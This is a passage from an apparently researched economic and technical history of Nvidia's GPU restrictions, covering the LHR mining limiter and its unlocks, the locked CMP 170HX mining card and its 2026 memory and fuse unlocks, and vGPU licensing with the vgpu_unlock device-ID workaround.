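There is no evidence that the stolen data led to the unlocks, though nobody can rule it out while the method is secret. The unlocks arrived about ten weeks after the theft, and two teams succeeded within a day of each other. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* called this suspicious and wondered whether the teams had been in touch, or whether Nvidia had helped them, but had no evidence for either idea. The new software also covered the second version of the limiter but not the third, which matches what Lapsus$ had said about its own tool. The timing and the match suggest little, because most restricted cards had the second version, so any developer would have started there, and the developers had been making steady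 progress since the previous August. PC Gamer thought Lapsus$ never got the chance to publish its bypass, since police appeared to have arrested its members.

The third version of the limiter, on the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, did not last much longer. In early May Tom's Hardware still got only about 65 MH/s from the 12 GB card. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that on 19 May NiceHash released software that recovered 90 percent of full speed. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* estimated that the 12 GB card would then reach about 104 MH/s. A reader commented under the article that NBMiner had offered the same unlock more than a week earlier.

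The third version was therefore bypassed about four months after its release, but only days or weeks after its predecessor. The short gap suggests that Nvidia had revised its design without replacing whatever the miners had learned to exploit, though it doesn't prove that the two versions shared a flaw.

### How much mining the limiter prevented

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, when it switched to having people who had deposited coins confirm transactions. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* gives the date. The RTX 3080 Ti had gone on sale on 3 June 2021 (Burnes, 2021, *GeForce RTX 3080 Ti, The New Gaming Flagship, Out Now*), so an owner could mine Ethereum with it for 469 days. For an owner who bought the card on the first day, ran it constantly, and installed each new version of NBMiner as it came out, the 2Miners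 measurements give the following totals, taking the middle of each range and 116 MH/s for the last period.

| Period | Days | Speed (MH/s) | Days × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June to 15 August 2021 | 73 | 64 | 4,672 |
| 15 August to 24 November 2021 | 101 | 77.5 | 7,828 |
| 24 November 2021 to 8 May 2022 | 165 | 84 | 13,860 |
| 8 May to 15 September 2022 | 130 | 116 | 15,080 |
| Total | 469 | | 41,440 |

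Dividing 41,440 by 469 gives an average of 88.4 MH/s, which is 76 percent of 116 MH/s. Over the card's whole mining life, the limiter reduced this owner's mining output by about a quarter, compared with 45 percent for an owner who did nothing.

The average doesn't depend much on which bypasses an owner installed or when. Switching to T-Rex in October would have raised it to 77 percent. An owner who installed only the full unlock, and not the partial bypasses, would have averaged 68 percent.

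But this calculation counts every day equally, even though mining paid more on some days than on others. In September 2021, Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3080 Ti could net more than $5 a day. By May 2022, it earned about $3.50 even at full speed. The owner averaged only 67 percent of full speed before the full unlock, when mining mostly paid better, so the limiter cost this owner more than a quarter of the income.

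Someone with an early RTX 3060 and the leaked driver lost almost no mining speed after the first three weeks. A 12 GB RTX 3080 bought in January 2022 ran near half speed for about four months and at 90 percent for another four, averaging around 70 percent.

### Whether LHR changed who bought the cards

Nvidia wanted to slow miners down so that they would buy fewer cards and it could get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers".

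LHR could achieve only so much. TechPowerUp estimated that miners and scalpers got about 25 percent of current cards in the first quarter of 2021, or 700,000 cards. If LHR had driven all of these buyers away, everyone else would have had a third more cards available. That would have been a big improvement, but Tom's Hardware judged in June 2021, in its monthly price reports *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), that there still would not have been enough.

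In the quarter that ended on 1 August 2021, LHR cards already made up over 80 percent of shipments of Nvidia's current GeForce generation, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. A miner who wanted a new Nvidia card therefore had to buy a limited one, find leftover stock, or buy one of the company's CMP mining cards. The CMP cards brought in $266 million that quarter, well short of the $400 million that Nvidia had originally expected, as its finance chief said in NVIDIA's *Earnings Call Transcript*. Miners may have been content with limited GeForce cards, or they may have been buying less hardware overall because mining was less profitable than in the spring.

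#### What miners said

Digital Money Box's *Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate Tech to Stop Crypto Miners 'Was Pointless'* reports on PCMag's early 2022 interviews with several miners, who were scornful of the limiter. Blake Teeter, a miner in Colorado who made about $4,500 a month, had added LHR cards to an existing collection and called the limiter pointless. Tim Tarshis owned 30 limited RTX 3060s. NiceHash said that LHR "did not discourage miners at all".

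The miners' reasons for buying limited cards are believable. The first programs had already recovered about 70 percent of full speed, and cards were so scarce that miners took what they could find, as Mui summarises in *NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate Limiter Is Pointless, Cryptocurrency Miners Say*. One miner told PCMag that scalpers were "taking everything" else. But people who own 30 limited cards are not a fair sample, because anyone the limiter had deterred from buying would have had no such cards to talk about. NiceHash also earns its money from mining. Even these miners preferred cards without the limiter when they had the choice, according to Mein-MMO's *Nvidia's crypto lock should secure new graphics cards for gamers*.

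Digital Money Box adds that Ethereum's total hash rate was at a record, above a billion MH/s. Miners were clearly still adding hardware, but the total doesn't show how much of the hash rate came from limited GeForce cards, because it also includes older cards, AMD's cards and specialised machines.

#### What the prices show

Prices are better evidence, because they reflect what people did. The best comparison would be between limited and unlimited versions of the same card. Tom's Hardware did not separate them, though its report on December 2021 said the older unlimited versions "definitely carry a price premium". A forum user called legcramp, apparently writing in early 2022, reported prices of $800 for a limited RTX 3060 Ti and $900 for an unlimited one, with no difference for the RTX 3080. These figures come from one person's look at some listings, but if they are roughly right, limited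 cards were discounted by at most about 11 percent, even though the available bypasses still left them about 30 percent slower at mining. Either gamers, who didn't care about the limiter, were keeping prices up, or miners no longer expected to mine for long.

A comparison of the RTX 3090 with the RTX 3080 Ti is less clean but has more data. The 3090, which never had a limiter, mined at 121 MH/s, and the 3080 Ti, which always had one, would have mined at 116 MH/s without it. The table gives average eBay prices from Tom's Hardware and the mining speed per $1,000. The 3080 Ti speeds are for the best NBMiner version available at the time.

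| Month | RTX 3090 | RTX 3080 Ti | MH/s per $1,000, 3090 | MH/s per $1,000, 3080 Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | $3,002 | $2,307 | 40 | 28 |
| September 2021 | $2,750 | $1,817 | 44 | 43 |
| December 2021 | $2,918 | $1,992 | 41 | 42 |
| February 2022 | $2,341 | $1,721 | 52 | 49 |
| May 2022, after the unlock | $1,438 | $1,134 | 84 | 102 |
| July 2022 | $1,057 | $901 | 114 | 129 |

In June 2021, when no bypass was yet available, the RTX 3080 Ti was a poor buy for miners, yet it still sold for 1.9 times its list price. The RTX 3080, many of which still had no limiter, sold for 2.8 times its list price. The 3080 Ti's markup was smaller, but gamers were still not getting the better price Nvidia had promised them.

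From September to February the two cards offered nearly the same mining speed per dollar. Miners would explain this if they were buying both cards and paid less for the 3080 Ti in proportion to the speed that the bypasses had not recovered. If so, LHR lowered the price of limited cards but didn't keep miners from buying them. The similarity could also be a coincidence, since the 3090 has twice the memory and a higher list price and would have cost more even without mining.

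After the full unlock the 3080 Ti became clearly the better card for mining, but its price fell because miners were leaving. Tom's Hardware had seen signs of an exodus in April, before the unlock, when graphics card prices dropped about 15 percent in a month. By early July they were down 57 percent on average since the start of the year, according to its *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January*. Miners in China were selling off RTX 3080s for as little as $523. If removing the limiter brought any miners back, the fall in coin prices hid the effect on card prices.

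#### What cannot be separated

The fall in coin prices also makes it hard to measure what LHR achieved when it was introduced. LHR cards went on sale in late May and June 2021, just as mining profits were dropping from their peak. TechPowerUp reported that over those weeks the RTX 3090's price fell 32 percent and the 3080's and 3070's about 25 percent. If LHR had been the main cause, miners should have competed harder for the 3090, which had no limiter, and pushed its price up. However, Tom's Hardware, comparing slightly different weeks, found that the 3090 fell only 4 percent, while the three models that Nvidia had just begun to limit fell between 9 and 13 percent. LHR could explain that pattern, but so could the launch of two new models in June, which Tom's Hardware thought might be partly responsible.

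Nvidia had better data than anyone, but it could not determine how much cryptocurrency mining contributed to its gaming revenue either. In August 2021 its finance chief said the contribution was difficult to quantify. A year later gaming revenue fell 44 percent in one quarter, and the company still could not say how much of the drop was due to miners, according to FXStreet's *Nvidia cites limited visibility into crypto mining's impact on Q2 results* (2022).

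The record supports at most a modest effect. LHR made the cards worth less to miners, especially in the summer of 2021 before the first partial bypass, and this probably lowered prices somewhat. There is no good evidence that it moved a large number of cards from miners to gamers, and the shortage ended when mining stopped being profitable.

### Nvidia removes the limiter

In October 2022, a month after Ethereum mining ended, owners of LHR cards noticed that their hash rates had gone up. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had dropped the limiter from its Windows driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes. The new Linux driver lacked it too, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*. PC Gamer tried the Windows driver with Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin that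 still used almost the same algorithm, and its RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 MH/s to over 103.

A new driver was again enough to lift the limit, as in March 2021. Although the limiter was said to involve silicon and firmware too, the card mined at full speed whenever Nvidia's driver did not enforce the limit.

TechPowerUp saw the change as a last attempt to clear unsold RTX 30 cards. PC Gamer found this implausible because hardly any miners were left to buy them. It calculated that, at the energy prices of the time, a card drawing 300 watts would have had to mine Ethereum Classic at about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even. That was nearly six times what PC Gamer's RTX 3080 Ti could do.

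## A restricted data-centre chip: the CMP 170HX

While LHR slowed mining on gaming cards, Nvidia also sold a line of cards for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), which mined at full speed but did most other work badly. The most powerful of them, the CMP 170HX, contained the same GA100 chip as the A100, Nvidia's top data-centre processor at the time. Anyone who could lift the card's limits would get much of an A100's capability for a small part of the price. It took nearly five years, but people lifted most of the limits in 2026.

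Nvidia announced the CMP line in February 2021, together with the RTX 3060's limiter, and hoped that miners would buy CMPs and leave GeForce cards to gamers. In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing Kangwei, an independent researcher, reports that the line's revenue rose from $155 million in its first quarter to $266 million in the next, then fell to $105 million and $24 million. The 170HX came out on 1 September 2021 at $4,299, according to TechPowerUp, and HEXUS soon found a shop in Dubai selling it for $4,500, with discounts for bulk orders. Xing estimates that Nvidia sold between 12,000 and 37,000 of them, depending on whether the card brought in 10 or 30 percent of the line's revenue, and thinks such estimates are too low.

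### What Nvidia cut

The card was very good at its intended job, mining Ethereum. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* reported about 165 MH/s, compared with 121 MH/s for the RTX 3090. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, niconiconi's October 2023 review of the card, measured a memory bandwidth of 1,355 GB/s. Each mining attempt reads 8,192 bytes, so that bandwidth is enough for 165 million attempts per second, which means the card mined as fast as its memory allowed.

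Nvidia limited nearly everything on the CMP 170HX that mining didn't need. The most unusual limit was on a single instruction, fused multiply-add (FMA), which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, a × b + c, doing both operations in the time of one. Scientific and AI programs spend much of their time on this calculation. Matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in running a neural network, consists almost entirely of it. The card executes FMA at about one thirty-second of the normal speed.

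In single precision, the common format that stores each number in 32 bits, the chip has a theoretical speed of 12.6 trillion operations per second. With FMA slowed, it reached 0.39 trillion, which niconiconi points out is slower than a graphics card from 15 years earlier. Double precision, the 64-bit format that many scientific programs need, fell from a theoretical 6.3 trillion to about 0.18 trillion. Miners lost nothing, because Ethash uses only whole numbers. On whole numbers, the card ran at 62.5 percent of an A100's speed. That is about what one would expect, since the card has 70 active multiprocessors, the blocks of circuits that do the arithmetic, and an A100 has 108.

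The second cut was to memory. According to Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, the 8 GB version of the card carries 80 GB, but programs could use only a tenth of it. Ethash's table took up about 5 GB by the end of Ethereum mining, so 8 GB was plenty for mining but very little for running a large AI model.

Nvidia also slowed the link between the card and its host computer. niconiconi measured 0.85 GB/s, where an A100's link can carry roughly 32 GB/s in each direction. A setting in the chip or its firmware held each lane of the link to the speed of a 2003 standard, and only 4 of the 16 lanes worked because Nvidia had left small parts off the circuit board. The card also lacked NVLink, the fast connection that lets several A100s exchange data directly. Apart from the missing parts, its board was so similar to the A100's that niconiconi used leaked A100 schematics to help repair a broken CMP 170HX.

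Most of these limits are feature locks, so a program could not avoid them by imitating mining. They also closely fit McAfee's condition for a profitable restriction, because they made the card nearly worthless to the data-centre customers who would pay most for a GA100 without reducing its value to miners.

### Working around one slow instruction

Programs can get around the FMA slowdown by multiplying and then adding with two ordinary instructions, which Nvidia had not slowed nearly as much in single precision.

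The card normally finishes an FMA, which counts as two operations, in one step, but the restriction slows this to 32 steps. A separate multiplication and addition take one step each, so together they are 16 times as fast as the slowed FMA. Sixteen times 0.39 trillion is about 6.2 trillion, which is what both niconiconi and Xing measured. That rate is half the theoretical figure because the program needs two instructions instead of one. This partial bypass required no change to the card, its driver or its firmware.

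In double precision, the same substitution halved the card's speed. niconiconi measured 0.18 trillion operations per second with FMA and 0.09 trillion without it. This is what we would expect if the card slows every double-precision instruction equally, since the substitution replaces one slow instruction with two. So Nvidia could restrict a whole type of arithmetic, and did so for double precision, but left single-precision multiplication and addition usable.

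A limit on one instruction can be bypassed by this kind of substitution because a general-purpose processor can reach the same result in many ways. To prevent it, the vendor has to slow every instruction that could replace the restricted one, and its customers may need some of them. Even the double-precision limit could in principle be bypassed, since software can build floating-point results out of many whole-number operations, as it had to on the 486SX. This would be very slow, but Nvidia couldn't have slowed whole-number arithmetic without slowing mining.

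niconiconi thinks Nvidia chose FMA because slowing it was enough to make the card useless with existing software. Most programs and standard mathematical libraries rely on FMA, often in hand-tuned routines, so an owner would have to rewrite them, and many come without source code. Removing FMA can also change the answers slightly. The fused instruction rounds its result once, but a separate multiplication and addition round twice, and some programs depend on the extra accuracy.

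Owners who could make the change sometimes gained much more than would be expected from the arithmetic figures. niconiconi tested a fluid simulation that needs a lot of memory bandwidth and relatively little arithmetic. The card updated 2,276 million grid cells per second with the original program and 7,681 million, or 90 percent of an A100's speed, after niconiconi changed two lines. Half of the card's arithmetic speed was still missing, but the simulation didn't need it because memory was again the bottleneck.

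AI programs gained less from avoiding FMA. Xing tested the card in 2025 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model small enough to fit in 8 GB, in several versions that stored the model's numbers in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer. Avoiding FMA more than doubled the speed at which the most compressed version processed prompts, but did not speed up the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. Even without FMA, the card processed prompts at 14 to 45 percent of the speed Xing expected from an A100 scaled down to 70 multiprocessors.

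The card did better at writing answers, reaching 50 to 78 percent of the expected speed with the compressed versions. It must read most of the model from memory again to produce each new word, so this stage depends on memory bandwidth, which Nvidia had not cut. Xing attributed the poor result on prompts partly to the tensor cores, circuits for multiplying matrices, which seemed not to be working. PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use, was also too large and complicated for Xing to adapt easily.

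Buyers seem to have thought the partial bypass was worth little. By October 2023, according to niconiconi, closed mining farms were selling the card in China for $400 to $500, about a tenth of its original price. The substitution was public from then on, but the price fell further.

### The 2026 unlock

The restrictions that mattered most, especially the one on memory, looked much harder to remove. niconiconi thought modified firmware was unlikely to get past them, because the card's firmware was signed. In 2025 Xing still treated full recovery as a theoretical possibility, and warned that even an open-source driver might not help if a processor inside the chip enforced the limits.

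By July 2026 owners were using cards with 64 GB of memory. In August Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that software alone could raise the 8 GB cards to 64 GB and a less common 10 GB version to 40 GB. The unlock exploited a flaw in security code that Nvidia had signed. It is reusable, and according to Popular AI's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (2026), it requires no soldering and the owner can reverse it.

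The most detailed measurements come from *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. It includes results an unnamed tester obtained in July on eight rented cards. The table compares them with the earlier results from niconiconi and Xing. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| | As sold | Avoiding FMA | After the software unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
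| Single precision | 0.39 | 6.2 | 12.6 |
| Double precision | 0.18 | 0.09 | 11.6 |
| Half precision | 42 | 42 | 162.7 |
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 8 GB | 64 GB |
| Link to the host | 0.85 GB/s | 0.85 GB/s | about 1 GB/s |

The results are plausible, though they deserve some suspicion because they were posted anonymously on a forum. The single-precision speed is almost exactly what 70 multiprocessors should deliver with FMA at full speed. Half precision, the 16-bit format that AI programs often use, rose nearly fourfold, which means the tensor cores were working after all. The tensor cores probably also explain why double precision exceeded the theoretical 6.3 trillion operations per second, since that figure excludes them.

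Some press coverage gives a single-precision speed of 94 trillion operations per second, which would be about 240 times the locked card's 0.39 trillion. But the same coverage says the unlock made the card 31 times as fast, a figure also given in the headline of King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). A 31-fold gain would give about 12 trillion, in line with the forum's measurement.

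The extra memory changed what the card could do far more than the extra arithmetic did. Xing had been limited to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. After the unlock, a single card ran a compressed model with 72 billion parameters and generated about 27 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, faster than most people read. The eight cards together ran GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, at about 30 tokens per second.

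Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* warns that some cards are stable only at lower capacities, and suggests that 32 or 40 GB is more realistic for many of them. All eight of the rented cards passed a full memory test at 64 GB, but they may not be typical, because owners have good reason to rent out cards that work. Some early reports said the 10 GB version could reach 80 GB. According to Popular AI, such a card could be made to report 80 GB, but programs hung or failed when they tried to use more than about 40 GB.

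Prices rose within days. Forum members remembered the card costing $150 to $200 before the news and $600 on the day the news came out. Some sellers on Alibaba, the Chinese trading site, told buyers who had already paid $500 or $600 that they must pay double or cancel. One member bought ten cards at about $1,100 each, and Digital Citizen soon found listings between $1,200 and $2,000. Used cards had sold for $400 to $500 in 2023, so their price had fallen by more than half before rising above $1,000.

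This jump in price roughly reflects the value the locks had removed, though it probably understates it, because the risk of a bad card still lowered what buyers would pay. Most of the gain went to people who already owned a CMP 170HX when the news broke. Later buyers could no longer use the bypass to get a data-centre card for $200.

### A second bypass

The software unlock still left 16 GB of memory and a large part of the chip switched off. On 10 November 2026 a developer who publishes under the name Kate described a physical attack that re-enabled both. All 80 GB worked on nine of the ten 8 GB cards she examined, and the tenth had 64 GB, the same amount as with the software unlock.

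Nvidia had assumed that nobody could alter the settings in the chip's fuses after it left the factory. The extra equipment needed to do this costs only $8 to $10 (Leong, 2026, *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*), but Ernicke reports that the work requires soldering and one to 48 hours of repeated attempts, and that a mistake can ruin the card. The changes are permanent. According to Popular AI, other owners have since repeated the result, including a hobbyist who took nearly 15 hours with help from AI coding tools, but some have failed.

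The modified cards had between 120 and 126 working multiprocessors, compared with 108 in an A100. In Kate's test of half-precision arithmetic, a modified card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second, an A100 reached 72.5 trillion, and a card with only the software unlock reached 50.1 trillion. The extra multiprocessors explain the gain over the software unlock, since their number rose 1.71 times, from 70 to 120, and so did the speed. They explain only part of the 18 percent lead over the A100, because 120 is only 11 percent more than 108. A difference in clock speed may explain the rest.

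Headlines that called the card faster than an A100 were exaggerated. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, pointed out that the claim rested on one benchmark. That benchmark measured ordinary half-precision FMA and left out the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI work. In the July tests, cards with only the software unlock had already reached 162.7 trillion with the tensor cores, so the benchmark's 85.9 trillion is a poor guide to how fast the modified card would run a model.

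Kate's results also bear on why Nvidia disabled the circuits. Tom's Hardware says Nvidia made the CMP 170HX from chips that were defective or fell short of the A100's standards. If so, much of the disabled memory and many of the disabled multiprocessors should have been faulty. In her sample, nearly all of them worked, and the chips had more good multiprocessors than an A100 needs. Ernicke is right that ten cards can't settle the question. A chip can also miss a standard for reasons these tests don't reveal, such as using too much power or failing early. But Nvidia evidently disabled many working circuits, and neither bypass could have recovered much if they had been faulty.

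According to the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu's *80 GB VRAM-ra hackelték az Nvidia bányászkártyáját* (2026), Kate told Nvidia about the weakness before she published it. Nvidia is not known to have responded publicly. It probably could not repair the cards already in use, because this weakness is in the chip's circuitry. It could correct the flawed security code behind the software unlock, but owners could keep the old version.

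### What still held

The software unlock did not restore the card's speed on 8-bit whole numbers, a format that some AI programs use because it is compact and fast. The July tester measured 44 trillion operations per second, nearly seven eighths below the roughly 325 trillion that an unrestricted card should have reached. That estimate is based on the A100, which handles this format twice as fast as half precision.

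Owners worked around this too, by storing a model's numbers in 4 bits to save memory and converting them to 16 bits for the arithmetic, which then runs at the restored half-precision speed. The remaining lock therefore does little to stop them from running language models, though it hinders programs already built around 8-bit arithmetic more.

The slow link was a more serious obstacle, though it mattered less than some people had expected. One forum member dismissed the card because of it and posted estimates of 2.5 to 4 tokens per second for a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, but a similar model was measured at 27 tokens per second. The link carries little data once a model is in the card's memory, so it has little effect on a single card beyond making the model slower to load.

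When several cards run one model together, how much data they exchange depends on how the owner divides the model. If each card holds a few complete layers, it only has to pass a small intermediate result to the next card, which is how the eight cards ran GLM-5.2. If the cards share the work within every layer, they have to exchange results constantly. In the July tests of a 72-billion-parameter model on two cards, sharing every layer made the cards process prompts about 2.6 times more slowly than giving each card complete layers.

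Training a model would usually send more data over the link than running one. In a common method, each card works on different data, and after every step the cards combine their proposed changes to the model. For a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, those changes total about 3 GB at 16 bits each. Sending them once would take three and a half seconds over a link of 0.85 GB/s, and about a tenth of a second over the A100's ordinary link to the host. The owners in the thread were running finished models, so their success is weak evidence that a group of these cards could train a large one.

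Leaving parts off the board restricted the PCIe link more effectively than any software setting, but an owner can solder them on. niconiconi expected this to be easy on the CMP 170HX, and by the summer of 2026 some owners had bought cards with all 16 lanes working. Connatser's *Crypto Mining Version of RTX 2080 Ti Crippled By PCIe Lanes* reports that Professional Review tried and failed to restore the 12 missing lanes on a related card, the CMP 50HX.

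Owners had also found ways to double the speed of each lane on the CMP 170HX. With all 16 lanes, this gives a link of about 8 GB/s, a quarter of the A100's. HardverFokusz.hu credits Kate's method with also enabling the A100's full link speed and NVLink, but Popular AI cautions that getting either to work can take further changes to the board and more software. Even with a setting that permits it, NVLink cannot work on a board that lacks the necessary parts.

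### Why the deep lock lasted five years

The limits on the CMP 170HX lasted for very different lengths of time. The FMA limit had a public workaround by October 2023, about two years after the card's release, and the workaround depended on nothing that Nvidia could have kept secret. The memory lock held from September 2021 until the summer of 2026. Kate's attack on the fuses came a few months later.

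The lock lasted five years, but for most of that time few people had much reason to attack it. Until September 2022 the card's owners could use it to mine Ethereum, for which 8 GB was enough. After that it was an obscure card that a hobbyist could buy for a few hundred dollars, and breaking the lock would have saved them a few thousand at most. niconiconi, who clearly had the skill to investigate, saw that the firmware was signed and concentrated on software that could run within the limits.

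By 2026, demand for AI hardware had made memory scarce and expensive, which Tom's Hardware gives as the reason people turned to old mining cards. The CMP 170HX contained up to 80 GB of very fast memory that its owners could not use. Nvidia could hardly have planned for this in 2021, when miners wanted bandwidth and had no use for more capacity. Breaking the lock was worth far more in 2026 than at launch, although the lock itself was no weaker.

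Demand may not be the only explanation. People who study a family of chips learn more about it over the years, and by 2026 AI tools could help with the work, as they helped the hobbyist who repeated Kate's attack. Other Nvidia locks were bypassed at about the same time. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reported that a firmware flaw had let people remove a limit that held some AI arithmetic on GeForce cards to half speed. Removing it doubled the peak rate of the RTX 4090's tensor cores.

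The oldest of those GeForce cards went on sale in 2018, so their lock had lasted up to eight years. Lack of access can't explain this, because the cards had been in millions of computers, where far more people could have examined them than ever owned a CMP 170HX. Better tools or the rising value of AI hardware could explain why both locks were bypassed within a few months of each other.

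## GPU virtualization licences and other limits enforced by drivers

The memory lock on the CMP 170HX depended on signed firmware and held for almost five years. Nvidia enforces some other valuable limits only in the driver, which runs on the owner's computer. Hobbyists bypassed several of these limits without attacking the chip, but Nvidia still makes money from the restricted features.

### One card, several virtual machines

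A virtual machine is a simulated computer, with its own operating system, that runs as a program on a real one. Many companies run their employees' desktops as virtual machines on a central server, and some of those employees need a graphics card for video or design software. The simplest arrangement, passthrough, gives a whole card to one virtual machine, which is wasteful if the user mostly writes documents. GPU virtualization, which Nvidia sells as vGPU, lets several virtual machines share a card. For example, Nvidia's A40 has 48 GB of memory, so 24 virtual machines can share it if each gets 2 GB.

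Nvidia controls vGPU in two places. On the server, its driver checks the card's model and permits sharing only on approved cards, mostly expensive ones for data centres and professionals. Inside each virtual machine, another Nvidia driver must obtain a licence.

The licence lets Nvidia charge different customers different prices for the same card. Nvidia's pricing guide lists a year's licence at $50 for an office desktop and $250 for a designer's workstation. Licences for 24 office desktops on that A40 would cost $1,200 a year, compared with $6,000 for 24 designers' workstations.

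Intel's On Demand processors store their own licences, but a virtual machine borrows its vGPU licence over the network from a licence server when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. A company therefore pays for the number of desktops running at once. NVIDIA's *vGPU FAQ* gives the example of a company with 500 users, of whom 300 are connected at any one time, which needs 300 licences. A digitally signed file gives each virtual machine the address of the licence server, and the driver checks the signature to make sure nobody has altered the file.

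### What happens without a licence

A virtual machine without a licence starts at full speed and slows down later. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software Client Licensing* (2024) gives the exact steps of this slowdown for desktops. NVIDIA's *Licensing* sets the current, stricter rules for AI and other computing work.

| Time since start | Desktops (2024 guide) | AI and computing (current rules) |
|---|---|---|
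| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | At most 15 frames per second; slower computing | Computing cut to an idle level |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second; computing stops; some programs fail | Computing still at an idle level |

"Computing" here means programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its graphics chips. A design program is jerky but usable at 15 frames per second, while few people would tolerate 3. The current rules are more lenient if a virtual machine had a licence and then lost contact with the server, letting it run at full speed for seven days by default. Whether or not it had a licence before, a slowed virtual machine returns to full speed as soon as it gets one.

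The driver does not check every licence that customers are supposed to buy. Some companies run one virtual machine that serves applications to many employees, each of whom needs a licence costing $10 a year. If 30 people use it at once, the software enforces one licence, and only the contract requires the other 29. According to NVIDIA's licensing guide, licences for several other arrangements, including passthrough for ordinary office programs, are enforced only by contract. In these cases the card's status report describes the product as licensed even if the virtual machine has borrowed no licence.

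### Why Nvidia slows the machine instead of stopping it

Nvidia's stated reason is that it doesn't want users to suffer when a customer briefly exceeds its number of licences or loses its connection to the server. Both can happen to customers who have paid. If a virtual machine crashes or someone switches it off abruptly, it doesn't return its licence, and the server holds it for seven days (NVIDIA, 2025). A company with 100 licences that discarded 15 test machines a day this way would run out within a week.

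A licence request can also fail if the clocks of the virtual machine and the server differ by more than ten minutes, according to NVIDIA's release notes. A common cause is that one of them did not adjust when daylight saving time began or ended. NVIDIA recommends its workstation licence for medical imaging software, among other uses. If a missing licence stopped the machine at once, a hospital that had paid in full could lose access to its scans because of a clock change.

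Tolerating unlicensed use for a short time costs Nvidia very little by comparison. At $250 a year, 20 minutes is worth about one cent and seven days about $5. Slowing the desktop probably also works well as a reminder, because employees complain to their IT department, which can fix the problem by buying more licences.

This reasoning applies less well to computing. A desktop at 15 frames per second still lets someone save their work, but an AI program running at an idle level has effectively stopped. So Nvidia cuts off AI customers who don't obtain a licence within 20 minutes, and is lenient only with those who had one and lost the connection. That makes sense if most accidental failures happen to customers whose licences have already worked.

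### How vgpu_unlock passed the model check

In April 2021, the technology press reported that enthusiasts had enabled GPU sharing on ordinary gaming cards with a tool called vgpu_unlock, which Open-IOV's *VGPU Unlock* credits to Jonathan Johansson. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* explains that the tool replaced the card's device ID, which the driver uses to identify the card's model, with the ID of an approved card. The driver then allowed the gaming card to be shared.

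This worked because Nvidia puts the same chips in gaming cards and in the models approved for GPU sharing. According to Notebookcheck's *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards*, the gaming card had to contain the same chip as an approved model. The chip already supported sharing, and only the driver's check prevented it. Nvidia assumed that the driver would receive the card's true identity, but the driver gets it through a computer that the owner controls.

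vgpu_unlock was a reusable bypass, and other programmers later produced versions that were faster and more up to date. But it addressed only the model check. Under Nvidia's rules, the virtual machines would still have needed licences to keep running at full speed.

The tool also required a server running Linux and did not work with VMware, a virtualization system widely used by companies, so Tom's Hardware judged it useless for most users. Windows could still run inside the virtual machines. *vgpu_unlock*, a copy of the project's page posted by 61s, warns that the tool may not work without adjustment and lists one generation of chips, Volta, as untested. In a comment on the Tom's Hardware article, a reader reported that the installation failed with a later Nvidia driver.

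It is unclear how well the tool covered newer cards. Tom's Hardware's list includes GA102, a chip from the RTX 30 series. However, *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards*, by Casas, reports that Nvidia said in March 2021 that GeForce cards do not support SR-IOV, a standard that lets one device appear to the computer as several. If sharing a newer card depends on SR-IOV, a false device ID would not be enough, because it can't add a function that the card doesn't support. The tool might therefore not work on some newer cards, but this is a guess.

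### A restriction Nvidia dropped itself

About two weeks before those reports, Nvidia had voluntarily removed a related restriction. Its GeForce drivers used to stop working in Windows, with a "Code 43" error, if they detected a virtual machine. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* reports that Nvidia built this in deliberately and that its Tesla and Quadro cards did not produce the error.

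Users had long avoided the error by hiding the virtual machine from the driver. This exploited the same weakness as vgpu_unlock did, since the driver could not independently check what kind of computer it was running on.

On 30 March 2021, Nvidia released driver 465.89, which allowed passthrough on GeForce cards, so owners no longer had to hide the virtual machine from the driver. Nvidia said this would help people who wanted to play Windows games on a Linux computer and developers testing code on both systems. TechRadar's *Nvidia finally switches on GeForce GPU Passthrough* said the change could be a godsend for the developers.

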